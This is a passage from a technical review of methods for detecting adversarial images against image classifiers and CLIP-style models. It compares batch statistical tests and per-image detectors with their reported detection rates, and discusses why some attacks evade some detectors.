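If both values are 3, T is 18 when they are uncorrelated but only 10 when their correlation is 0.8, because the first high value makes the second more likely.

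A permutation test then sets the threshold for T. The 5% limit on false alarms holds if the clean images used to estimate S are separate from those in the test. The measured false alarm rates on clean batches were close to 5%.

### A synthetic test that separates spread from stability

To check that each statistic measures what it should, Zhou and colleagues built a two-input classifier whose decision depends only on whether the first input is above or below zero. They drew 50 reference points and 50 new points and repeated each setting 200 times.

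In one series, they kept the new points' distance from the boundary fixed and increased their spread parameter from 0.05 to 0.40. The average VD rose from 0.0035 to 0.218, while PCD stayed at zero. In the other series, they kept the spread fixed and reduced the distance from 0.50 to 0.02. PCD rose from zero to 1.64, while VD stayed near 0.003.

The separation is clean because they designed the data to change one property at a time. They also measured both properties in real attacks on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. The change in spread was smallest for AutoAttack and largest for FGSM, and VD's power rose in the same order, from 26% to 79%. The two were almost guaranteed to agree, because VD is the square of the change in spread. The link between PCD and the distance to the boundary is more informative but weaker. FGSM images lay closest to a boundary and gave PCD its highest power, but this was only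 31%, compared with 22% for AutoAttack.

### Batches of 10 to 50 images

The main comparison uses PGD images with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues describe this ResNet-18 as having 64 penultimate activations, not the usual 512. Every image in each batch is adversarial. Besides SAMMD, they ran MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL, three tests that combine several MMD kernels.

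| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 65% | 76% | 83% |
| MMDAgg | 34% | 48% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| MMD-FUSE | 52% | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD | 49% | 83% | 96% | 99.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD detected every batch of ten without training or a sample of the attack. The SAMMD and VD rows use the same features, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of features.

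The size of the lead is less certain. Zhou and colleagues gave the three multi-kernel tests only two kernels each, to match the two statistics in USAD, although those tests normally use more. Their figures for SAMMD also vary, with a power of 83% in the table but 56% in a separate experiment with the same network, attack, budget and batch size of 50. VD and USAD scored 100% in both.

Power dropped quickly at the smallest budgets. With 50 images and a budget of 1/255, USAD detected 66% of PGD batches and 30% of AutoAttack batches, while SAMMD detected 19% and 16%. At 2/255, USAD detected every AutoAttack batch.

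### ImageNet and other networks

On ImageNet, the target was ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family. The table shows the power with 50 images and a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CW | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 47% | 95% | 94% | 99% |
| PGD | 45% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| FGSM | 40% | 93% | 52% | 97% |

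At 1/255, USAD's power fell to 22% on PGD and 14% on FGSM but was still 75% on AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues attacked only 500 photographs for each ImageNet setting and drew all the adversarial batches from them, so the 1,000 repetitions reuse the same images many times.

VD also performed poorly on other networks. On ViT-B-16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, VD detected 53% of FGSM batches at 1/255 and only 64% at 8/255, while PCD detected all of them at both budgets. On WideResNet-28, a wider network trained on CIFAR-10, VD detected 32% of PGD batches and 48% of CW batches at 4/255. PCD detected 94% and 91%, and USAD detected 96% and 95%. How much an attack changes the spread evidently depends on the network, so a defender could not have predicted these results by testing VD only on ResNet-18.

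When Zhou and colleagues made PGD images against WideResNet-28, VD detected 32% of the batches using that network's own features but all of them using features from ResNet-18. The theory of attacked features does not predict this result. Selection may explain part of it, because Zhou and colleagues test only images that fool the classifier they are defending. If they applied that rule here, the batches contained only images that had moved ResNet-18's features far enough to change its label.

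The advantage also held for Sparse-PGD, which changes between 10 and 100 pixels rather than every pixel slightly. Zhou and colleagues found that USAD detected all or nearly all of the Sparse-PGD batches.

### Batches that mix clean and adversarial images

Most images in a real stream may be clean, so Zhou and colleagues lowered the fraction of adversarial images in the batch, keeping the batch size at 50 CIFAR-10 images and the perturbation budget at 4/255.

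| Test | 100% adversarial | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 83% | 62% | 34% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| MMDAgg | 100% | 100% | 99% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| PCD | 99.6% | 95% | 36% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 78% | 6% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |

The last column shows the rate of false alarms. When ten of the 50 images were adversarial, VD alone detected more than twice as many batches as USAD. PCD added little but noise.

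A second experiment tested contamination fractions as low as 1%, using a stronger attack (PGD at 8/255), 100 reference images and batches of up to 1,000. The effective sample in the bottom row is nm/(n+m), where n is the number of reference images and m is the batch size.

| Test and contamination fraction | 50 images | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD, 10% | 65% | 84% | 89% | 93% | 96% |
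| MMD-DUAL, 10% | 19% | 31% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| SAMMD, 10% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| USAD, 5% | 15% | 27% | 32% | 37% | 40% |
| USAD, 2% | 5% | 11% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| USAD, 1% | 4% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Effective sample | 33 | 50 | 67 | 83 | 91 |

At 10%, SAMMD stayed near its 5% false-alarm rate at every batch size, so even 100 adversarial images among 1,000 gave it nothing to work with. At 1% to 2%, none of the tests had much power. (The entry for 1% of 50 images measures false alarms, because half an image rounds down to none.)

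### How many images a test needs

The rows of that table follow a rule that Zhou and colleagues derive from the formulas. If a share η of the incoming images is adversarial, the distribution of the batch is a mixture, (1−η)·P + η·A, where A is the distribution of adversarial images. The average of the covariance kernel over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so the distance that PCD measures is η times the distance for a fully adversarial batch. The gap in spread also carries a factor of η. Write Δ for the rest of the gap, N for the effective sample nm/(n+m), α for the false-alarm rate and β for the acceptable rate of missed batches. Up to constants, the test works when

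N·η²·Δ² ≥ log(1/α) + log(1/β)

Because the contamination fraction η is squared, halving it means the defender needs four times the effective sample N. The experiment agrees well with this. Power was 65% at 10% contamination and 50 images (N·η² = 0.33), 40% at 5% contamination and 1,000 images (N·η² = 0.23), and 11% at 2% contamination and 1,000 images (N·η² = 0.04).

The effective sample cannot exceed the smaller of the reference set and the incoming batch. With 100 reference images, it is 91 for a batch of 1,000 and 99 for a batch of 10,000, so collecting more incoming images soon helps very little. USAD had 65% power at 10% contamination. Matching that power at 5% would take an effective sample of 133, which is impossible with 100 reference images but possible with 1,000 and a batch of 154. At 2%, it would take an effective sample of 833, which requires a batch of 5,000 with 1,000 reference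 images. At 1%, it would take 3,333, which 10,000 reference images and a batch of 5,000 would provide.

The poor results at low contamination are partly due to a small reference set, which could usually be enlarged because clean images are easy to collect. But these estimates assume that the clean part of the batch matches the reference set exactly, and larger samples also make a test more likely to flag a benign shift.

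For VD, the size of Δ itself depends on the mixture:

Δ = |V(P) − V(A) − (1−η)·MMD²(P, A)|

Mixing two separate groups of features increases the overall spread, and the MMD term accounts for this. If adversarial images have a wider spread than clean ones, as in Zhou and colleagues' plot, the two effects add up, and Δ is larger in a diluted batch than in a pure one. This may be why VD worked so well with 80% clean images. If adversarial images have a narrower spread than clean ones, the effects oppose each other. Suppose V(P) is 0.50, V(A) is 0.40 and the MMD² between them is 0.20. In a batch that is half adversarial, Δ is 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20, which is zero. VD would then miss the attack at any sample size, and only PCD could detect it.

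### Why adding MMD lowered the power

USAD ignores shifts in the centre of the features. Zhou and colleagues tried adding MMD as a third statistic to detect these shifts, but this reduced the test's power against weak PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, power fell from 77% to 61% at 1/255 and from 78% to 70% at 2/255. From 3/255 upwards, both versions detected every batch.

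Each added statistic brings its own random variation, so the threshold has to rise, and a statistic that carries little signal does not make up for the higher threshold. If the statistics are independent and normally distributed and the test adds up their squares, a single statistic that the attack shifts by three standard deviations gives 85% power at the 5% level. Adding one that the attack does not affect lowers this to 77%, and adding two lowers it to 71%.

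*DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025), from which USAD takes its method of combination, found the same pattern. It tested combinations of MMD kernels on artificial data, and some sets of five kernels beat the full set of 20. In one comparison, three kernels each worked well alone. Pairing the first with the weaker of the other two gave more power than pairing it with the stronger, because the stronger one mostly captured the same information as the first. A fourth kernel differed most from the first but had little power alone, and pairing it with the first gave the least power of the three pairings. An added kernel therefore has to be strong enough to detect the shift and different enough to capture something the others miss.

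Adding PCD doesn't always help either. At 20% contamination, adding it to VD cut the power from 78% to 35%, a bigger loss than the simple calculation predicts. USAD, which combines the two, also uses a wider kernel than VD does alone, which may account for some of the loss. On WideResNet-28, however, VD alone missed two thirds of the PGD batches, while USAD caught most of them. VD also lost much more power than PCD when attackers tried to evade the test. A defender who doesn't know what the next attack will be can combine the two, but gives up some power in the cases where one would have been enough.

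Leaving out MMD also means that USAD would miss, at any batch size, an attack that moved every image's features by the same amount without changing their spread or their response to noise. The sets {2, 3} and {0, 1}, for example, have a VD of zero even though their means differ.

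## Experiments with detectors that judge one image at a time

When USAD flags a batch of 50 images, the defender still doesn't know which ones to reject. A per-image detector judges each image separately, but with only one image it can't compare averages or spreads between two sets of images. It can only measure how unusual the image's features are compared with those of many clean images. Researchers have defined "unusual" in several ways, and they still use three definitions from 2017 and 2018 as baselines.

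### Density around the predicted class

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that real images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images and that adversarial images fall outside it. They used the classifier's last hidden layer to detect adversarial images because they expected the region to have a simpler shape there than in pixel space.

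Their detector stores the features of the classifier's training images. When a new image x arrives, the classifier labels it, say as a turtle, and the detector compares its features φ(x) with those of the training turtles only:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A training image of a turtle adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are nearly the same as the test image's, and almost nothing if they are very different. A low total means that few training images of turtles have similar features, so the detector flags the test image. As with the kernel in an MMD test, the score works poorly if the width σ is too small or too large.

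To check the idea, Feinman and colleagues tracked the score during a BIM attack on handwritten digits. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the classifier's label changed. The attack was therefore moving the digit towards the wrong class. If it moves the digit close enough to that class, the density looks normal and the detector fails.

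Feinman and colleagues added a second score for such cases, based on dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. They kept dropout on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the output varied. Large variation means that the network's answer is uncertain. They combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each.

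The combination had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. These figures are harder to reach than they look, because half of the images that the detector had to pass carried random noise of the same size as the attack. On the other hand, the logistic regression had learned from examples of every attack in the test. The CIFAR-10 results differ a lot between attacks:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average length of the change | Density fell | Uncertainty rose | AUROC of the combination |
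|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.74 | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 0.48 | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| BIM, continued well past that point | 2.14 | 99% | 4% | 95% |
| JSMA | 3.45 | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| CW, few-pixel version | 2.70 | 92% | 93% | 92% |

(The middle columns compare each adversarial image with its own clean original.)

Comparing the two versions of BIM shows why using two scores helps. Continuing the attack makes the classifier so confident in the wrong label that dropping units hardly changes its output, and the uncertainty falls below that of the clean image. But the features end up in a region with few training images, so the density score detects the attack.

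The 92% on CW doesn't apply to the more common version of the attack, which keeps the total length of the change small. Feinman and colleagues used the version that changes as few pixels as possible, and it changed those pixels drastically. The lengths in the table are straight-line distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On that scale, changing all 3,072 values of an image by the usual 8/255 would give a length of only 1.74.

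### Local dimensionality and distance to class centres

Ma and colleagues proposed an alternative to density in 2018. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a point. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many of them. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. The speed of this growth therefore gives the dimension. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, use the standard estimate from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image's features and those of its k nearest clean neighbours:

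LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(rⱼ / r_max) ]

where r_max is the largest of the distances. If four neighbours lie at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the estimate is 3.5. If they lie at 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, it is 22.6. LID is high when all the neighbours are almost equally far away. A point hovering above a sheet of paper is in this position with respect to the points on the sheet, which is why a high LID suggests that an image has left the region of clean ones. Ma and colleagues computed LID at many layers of the network instead of only the last, and kept the cost down by searching for neighbours in small random batches.

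Lee and colleagues, also in 2018, measured the distance from an image's features z to the centre of the nearest class:

d(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of the clean training images in class c, and Σ describes how the features vary around those averages. This score is the Mahalanobis distance, and like Hotelling's test it scales each direction by its normal variation. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Moving an image 0.5 away from its class average adds 0.06 to its score in the first direction and 25 in the second. A density score with one width σ for all directions weights both directions equally.

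*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for this detector of 99.9% for FGSM, 87.3% for CW and 83.4% for DeepFool. These are probably AUROCs, though the table doesn't name the measure. In these results, the detector was weakest against CW and DeepFool, the attacks that make the smallest changes.

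A later attempt to refine the score had mixed results. Lee and colleagues used one Σ for all classes, although the classes may vary in different ways. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave each class its own matrix, with a part that all the classes share, and estimated these matrices by a method that ignores outlying images or features. On CIFAR-10, this detector matched or beat both LID and the original Mahalanobis score against FGSM and BIM, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than the original score against CW and DeepFool.

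They blame unstable estimates, and the amount of data supports this explanation. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while a full covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries. Random projections to fewer dimensions made the estimation easier, but they also lose part of the shift, as in the worked example of 512 random directions. Lee and colleagues' single matrix describes the classes less precisely, but it is estimated from all 50,000 images.

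Another trial of the Mahalanobis score comes from Krakover and colleagues, who used it as a rival to their own detector.

### Ten prompts instead of the classifier's features

A4D, the detector of Krakover and colleagues, does not use the classifier under attack. It uses CLIP, which converts images and sentences into vectors of the same length and gives an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. A4D compares the image with ten sentences that describe damage rather than content, such as "An image with noise", "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image that contains tampering". It measures each match by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, so each image yields ten numbers.

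To learn which values are normal, the defender computes the same ten numbers for 200 clean images from that source. The detector then works in three steps.

1. For each prompt, subtract the average similarity of the clean images and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Find the ten weights (with squares that add up to 1) for which the weighted sum of these numbers varies most among the clean images. This is the first principal component.
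3. Score a new image by the same weighted sum.

If there were only two prompts and their values tended to rise and fall together, both weights would be 0.71, and an image two standard deviations above normal on each prompt would score 2.8.

The second step is an odd choice because it picks the direction in which clean images differ most from one another, and attacks may not push images that way. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction is suspicious, so the defender has to decide. In practice, using this step made little difference. On one classifier, the weighted sum had an average AUROC of 92.5% over seven attacks, compared with 91.0% for a variant that averages the prompts' percentiles.

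The choice of prompts matters more. Krakover and colleagues picked them by hand for how well each separated clean from attacked images in a validation set. "An image with noise" worked and is among the ten they chose, while "A noisy image" was useless against every attack, although the two mean the same thing to a person. They also preferred prompts whose scores did not rise and fall together, hoping to cover more kinds of attack.

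They call the method zero-shot because a defender needs no attacked images to run it, but they did use attacked images to design it. The AUROCs they report for DeiT-Small, one of their four classifiers, are identical to the validation figures they used to choose the weighted sum, so those results are not an independent test. The results for the other three classifiers better show how A4D performs, though the attacks are the same.

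The table shows AUROCs for those three on Tiny-ImageNet. All the attacks shown except CW have a budget of 8/255. The wavelet score measures noise in the pixels. The Mahalanobis score uses the attacked classifier's own layers, and Krakover and colleagues ran it once tuned separately for each attack and once without knowledge of the attack.

| Classifier | Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM | CW | Square | Average |
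|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | A4D | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 78.0% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| | Wavelet | 99.6% | 97.4% | 82.9% | 50.5% | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| | Mahalanobis, tuned | 67.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 55.3% | 62.1% | 77.0% |
| | Mahalanobis, untuned | 67.1% | 82.9% | 78.6% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-34 | A4D | 94.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 86.3% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| | Wavelet | 99.6% | 97.4% | 82.5% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 78.3% |
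| | Mahalanobis, tuned | 91.9% | 91.5% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 67.2% | 78.9% |
| | Mahalanobis, untuned | 91.9% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | A4D | 93.8% | 95.4% | 83.2% | 62.8% | 98.2% | 85.0% |
| | Wavelet | 94.1% | 87.3% | 69.9% | 50.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% |
| | Mahalanobis, tuned | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 74.6% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| | Mahalanobis, untuned | 96.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 59.8% | 90.3% | 83.4% |

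(The averages also include DeepFool and AutoAttack, except that the Mahalanobis averages for ConvNeXt-Tiny leave out AutoAttack.)

### Where the classifier's own features win and lose

On Wide ResNet, the tuned Mahalanobis score detects PGD and BIM almost perfectly but is close to chance on CW. This fits the margin argument, because PGD and BIM push the features far beyond the boundary between classes, while CW barely crosses it. The score reaches only 67% on FGSM, which changes the pixels as much as PGD does but in a single step that loses some of its effect because the network is nonlinear.

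On ResNet-34, the untuned version did worse than guessing against PGD. Its AUROC was 13%, which means that it rated a PGD image as more normal than a clean one in about 87% of pairs. On all four classifiers, its FGSM result is identical to the tuned version's, which suggests that Krakover and colleagues tuned it on FGSM and then applied it to the other attacks. If so, what it learned from FGSM led it to rank PGD images and clean ones in the wrong order. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 87%, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has no reason to reverse it.

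A4D leads on the other networks, but on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the tuned Mahalanobis score has the best average. The margin is larger than the table suggests because the Mahalanobis average leaves out AutoAttack. Over the six attacks that both detectors were tested on, the tuned Mahalanobis score averages 88.9%, the untuned version 83.4% and A4D 82.8%. Krakover and colleagues chose ResNet-34 because Lee and colleagues had designed the Mahalanobis detector for networks like it, yet the detector worked better on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which did not exist when the detector was published in 2018. Results for one network therefore may not carry over to another.

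A4D's performance also depends on which network the attack targets, even though A4D does not use the classifier. Its AUROC on BIM is 99.4% when the attack targets Wide ResNet and 83.2% when it targets ConvNeXt-Tiny. BIM follows the gradients of the network it targets, so its perturbations have different patterns on different networks, and some patterns show up less in CLIP's embedding.

### A "semantic" embedding also registers noise

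The transfer results of Li and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that CLIP would respond to attacks on other networks, but a detector can work even if an attack doesn't fool CLIP. Krakover and colleagues found that even small perturbations changed the angle between an image's embedding and that of its clean original. As the perturbation budget grew, the average embedding of attacked images moved steadily further from that of clean ones.

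CLIP's embedding, which researchers usually treat as a summary of what a picture shows, evidently also records how grainy the picture is. The results on Wide ResNet support this reading, because A4D and the wavelet score both reach 99.6% against FGSM. For an attack that covers the image with noise, the language model adds nothing to a simple measurement on the pixels. It does help against BIM and Square, where A4D leads the wavelet score by 17 and 23 points.

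Against CW and DeepFool, A4D drops to between 63% and 86%. Krakover and colleagues attribute this to the two attacks' tendency to make changes along edges already in the image. They ran an edge filter over 200 images and over the changes each attack made to them, and the two sets of edges matched more closely for CW and DeepFool than for the other attacks. A change along an existing edge slightly alters the edge's contrast, while the same change in a patch of sky looks like grain.

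The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only seven attacks on one classifier. CW and DeepFool also make the smallest changes, so size alone could explain the drop. Adding edge-shaped and random perturbations of equal size to the same photographs would test whether shape matters apart from size.

A simpler use of the embedding did worse on every attack. It scored each image by how close it lay to where strongly attacked images end up, and its AUROC was 93.9% on FGSM, 82.4% on BIM and 66.3% on CW.

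### Attacks on the embedding itself

GeoDetect, by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, instead protects systems that use a general-purpose model directly, for example by labelling a photograph with the caption CLIP scores as most similar. Attackers of these systems target the same model that the detector measures.

GeoDetect scores an image by comparing its embedding with those of a random batch of clean images, using four methods: LID, density, Mahalanobis distance and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. The defender uses a mixture of clean and attacked images to set the threshold or to train the logistic regression that combines LID values from different layers.

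Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also offer a theory of why this works. They found that most of the variation in the embeddings of CLIP and similar models lies in a few directions, more so than in an ordinary classifier. They then worked out the best way for an attacker to push an embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution. In a direction where clean embeddings have variance v, the attacked embedding keeps the fraction λ/(v + λ) of its original value, where λ is a constant. If λ is 1, it keeps a tenth of its value where the variance is 9 and 99% where the variance is 0.01. The attacked embedding stands out because it shrinks most in the directions where clean embeddings vary most.

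Experiments on CLIP confirmed that attacked embeddings had more of their length in directions that clean ones seldom use. The final theorem states that attacked embeddings lie farther from clean ones on average, but it assumes that they are more than three times as far from the clean region as any clean image is. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can stop long before reaching that distance.

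The scores were nearly perfect at detecting attacks that push the embedding with a budget of 8/255. With a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, all four reached an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 99.7% on ImageNet. The results were different for ALBEF, a model that computes an image embedding and a text embedding and then fuses them. The table shows results on ImageNet for one attack on the image embedding and one on the fused representation. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the attacked ones.

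| Score | Attack on the image embedding: AUROC | False alarms | Attack on the fused representation: AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 0.2% | 81.4% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 93.6% |
| Density | 96.8% | 16.9% | 66.8% | 81.8% |
| LID | 91.9% | 29.4% | 78.8% | 67.7% |

Three of the scores use only the output of the image encoder. An attack on the fused representation doesn't need to make that output unusual, and the nearest-neighbour score does no better than chance against it. GeoDetect also computes LID on the fused layer, and LID's performance drops less. The gap between the two scores is wider in a test on matching photographs to captions with TCL, another fused model. There, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 32.9% against the attack on the fused representation, and LID had 84.7%.

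A detector therefore has to measure the representation that the attack distorts, so the near-perfect results on CLIP may not carry over to attacks on an ordinary classifier.

### Response profiles

A4D asks CLIP about damage. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, ask it about ordinary content and look for strange patterns in the answers. Their detector compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories (animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant), and condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers:

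- Twenty-eight describe the categories. For each of the seven, the detector records the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum.
- Two describe how evenly the image's similarity is divided among the categories.
- Eight describe consistency between related prompts. The detector links each prompt to those with the most similar wording in CLIP's text embedding and measures how much the answers differ across the links, both before and after smoothing. An image that matches one animal strongly and all similar animals weakly gets a high value.
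- Two are Mahalanobis distances from clean images, for the two categories that the image matches best.
- Two describe how much the embedding and the answers change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast.
- One is the length of the image's embedding. (By the paper's own definition the length is always 1, so it carries no information unless the code computes it differently.)

A small neural network learns from labelled examples to tell clean profiles from adversarial ones, while CLIP stays fixed.

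Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked three CLIP-style models on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Besides PGD, CW and AutoAttack, they used MI-FGSM, which is an iterated FGSM with momentum, and Flow, which shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their colours. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was between 91.0% and 99.95%. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUROC on the other four attacks was between 90.1% and 99.8%. Its AUROC fell to about 80% when the attacker also targeted the detector.

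After training on PGD, the response-profile detector scored 90.4% to 98.7% on CW, compared with 63% to 86% for A4D, but the two studies tested different versions of the attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set CW's confidence parameter to 10, which makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a wide margin, and they attacked the same model that the detector uses. Their results don't show that response profiles would find the faintest CW images made against another classifier.

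They also tried a baseline that needs much less computation, the probability that the model assigns to its top class. It did poorly on STL-10, where its AUROC against CW was between 58% and 74%. On Tiny-ImageNet it beat the response profiles in six of 15 combinations of model and attack, but it was less consistent than the profiles, with an AUROC as low as 68%. With ViT-B/16 on that dataset, it reached at least 99.4% on all five attacks without any training on adversarial images, so these attacks on that model were easy to detect.

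Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested which groups of numbers mattered by removing them, using PGD images from CIFAR-10. The category numbers alone gave an AUROC of 94.7%. Adding the two stability numbers raised it to 97.8%, the largest gain from any single group, and the full set reached 98.7%. The PCD statistic in USAD also relies on instability under small changes, so this clue helps with both single images and batches. Measuring stability makes the detector slower, because CLIP has to process four versions of every image. Each image takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for the top-class probability.

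Their only direct comparison with the four kinds of score in GeoDetect used attackers who knew about each detector, so it doesn't show which approach is better against ordinary attacks.

### What AUROC hides when attacks are rare

How often an alarm is correct depends on the share of incoming images that are adversarial, which AUROC doesn't reflect. In the PGD experiment on CIFAR-10, the full response profile caught 92.9% of adversarial images while flagging 5% of clean ones. If a service received a million images, 1,000 of them adversarial, the detector would catch 929 of those and flag 49,950 clean images, so only about one alarm in 55 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could flag no more than 0.09% of clean images. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of clean test images.

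Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ widely at the threshold a defender would use. Three of GeoDetect's results have an AUROC of 96.6%, but catching 95% of the attacks would cause false alarms on 9%, 16% and 26% of clean images. The three results come from different models, scores and data.

A detector with a high AUROC can still do very badly at very low false-alarm rates. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to the grainiest 1% of clean photographs and ranks every adversarial image above the other 99%. Its AUROC is 99%, but on the stream with 1,000 adversarial images in a million, its first 9,990 alarms would all be false. For the same reason, small differences between high AUROCs can matter a great deal. The category numbers of the response profile have an AUROC only four points below that of the full set, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% they catch 74% of attacks, while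 the full set catches 93%.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas fix the threshold first instead of using the AUROC. They train one network on ordinary images and retrain a copy on images compressed with JPEG2000. The compression discards faint detail, including part of the perturbation, so the two networks tend to disagree about an attacked image. For each network, the detector takes the last-layer features of the image and of several copies with random noise added, and measures their distances from stored features of each class. The score is the straight-line distance between the two networks' lists of distances.

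They set the threshold so that every clean test image passed (10,000 images for CIFAR-10). At that threshold the detector caught at least 97% of the images from each of seven attacks on three datasets, including 100% of DeepFool and 97.8% of CW on CIFAR-10. If new clean images behaved like those 10,000, the false-alarm rate would be about one in 10,000. The stream above would then produce about 100 false alarms and more than 970 correct detections.

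No other detector in this section comes near that result on CW and DeepFool, but there are reasons for caution. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas give a perturbation size only for FGSM. They also counted every attacked image, whether or not it fooled the classifier. At their FGSM budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 62.7% of the altered images correctly, yet the detector flagged all of them. Its score evidently responds to the alteration itself, even when the alteration does not cause a misclassification.

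## Experiments on missed changes and false alarms

A feature test misses changes that don't affect the features and raises false alarms when harmless changes affect them. The data-processing inequality doesn't show how much a trained network ignores, so several experiments measured this by searching for very different images that a network treats alike.

### Different pictures with the same scores

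An ordinary classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a few scores, so nobody can run it backwards to see what it discarded. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built one that discards nothing until the end. It outputs as many numbers as it receives, and each step is exactly reversible. On ImageNet, it uses the first 1,000 outputs as class scores and ignores the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, between those of ResNet-50 (24.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%), so it is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary networks.

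Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores of one image with the outputs that the classifier ignores from another, then ran their reversible network backwards. The resulting image had exactly the first image's scores but looked like the second. They could pair almost any content with any set of scores, on ImageNet and on handwritten digits. ResNet-152 is not reversible, so they adjusted an image's pixels until its scores approximately matched those of an unrelated image, and the network failed in the same way.

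The ignored numbers were relevant to the task, since a second classifier trained on them alone recognised the classes better than the main one did. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the main classifier's failure to use them to the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards scores that predict the label but does not encourage the network to use the remaining evidence once they do.

To test this explanation, they added an easy clue to the MNIST digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the class. In another, each class had its own background texture. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it got 73.8% of the test digits wrong when the pixel was missing and 87.8% wrong when the textures no longer matched the classes. An extra loss that discourages the ignored numbers from predicting the class cut the reversible network's error rate from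 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with the mismatched textures.

An attacker could evade a detector that uses only class scores by copying the scores of clean images one by one. The batch would then have exactly the clean distribution of scores, so the detector would miss the attack however many images it tested. Separate tests on class scores did best in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, but none of their simulated shifts was designed to leave the scores unchanged.

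Tests on the penultimate layer can catch some changes that tests on the scores miss. The ten scores depend on only ten weighted sums of the 512 activations, so the activations can move in 502 directions without changing any score. The training images that Ilyas and colleagues made by matching penultimate activations show that tests on this layer can miss changes too. In both cases the pixel changes had no size limit, so neither result shows that an attacker could make such images while keeping the changes within 8/255.

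### Small changes that alter the true label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) limited the size of the changes. They looked for small changes that alter what a person sees but not the classifier's prediction, such as turning a 3 into a 5 that the network still labels 3. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial image.

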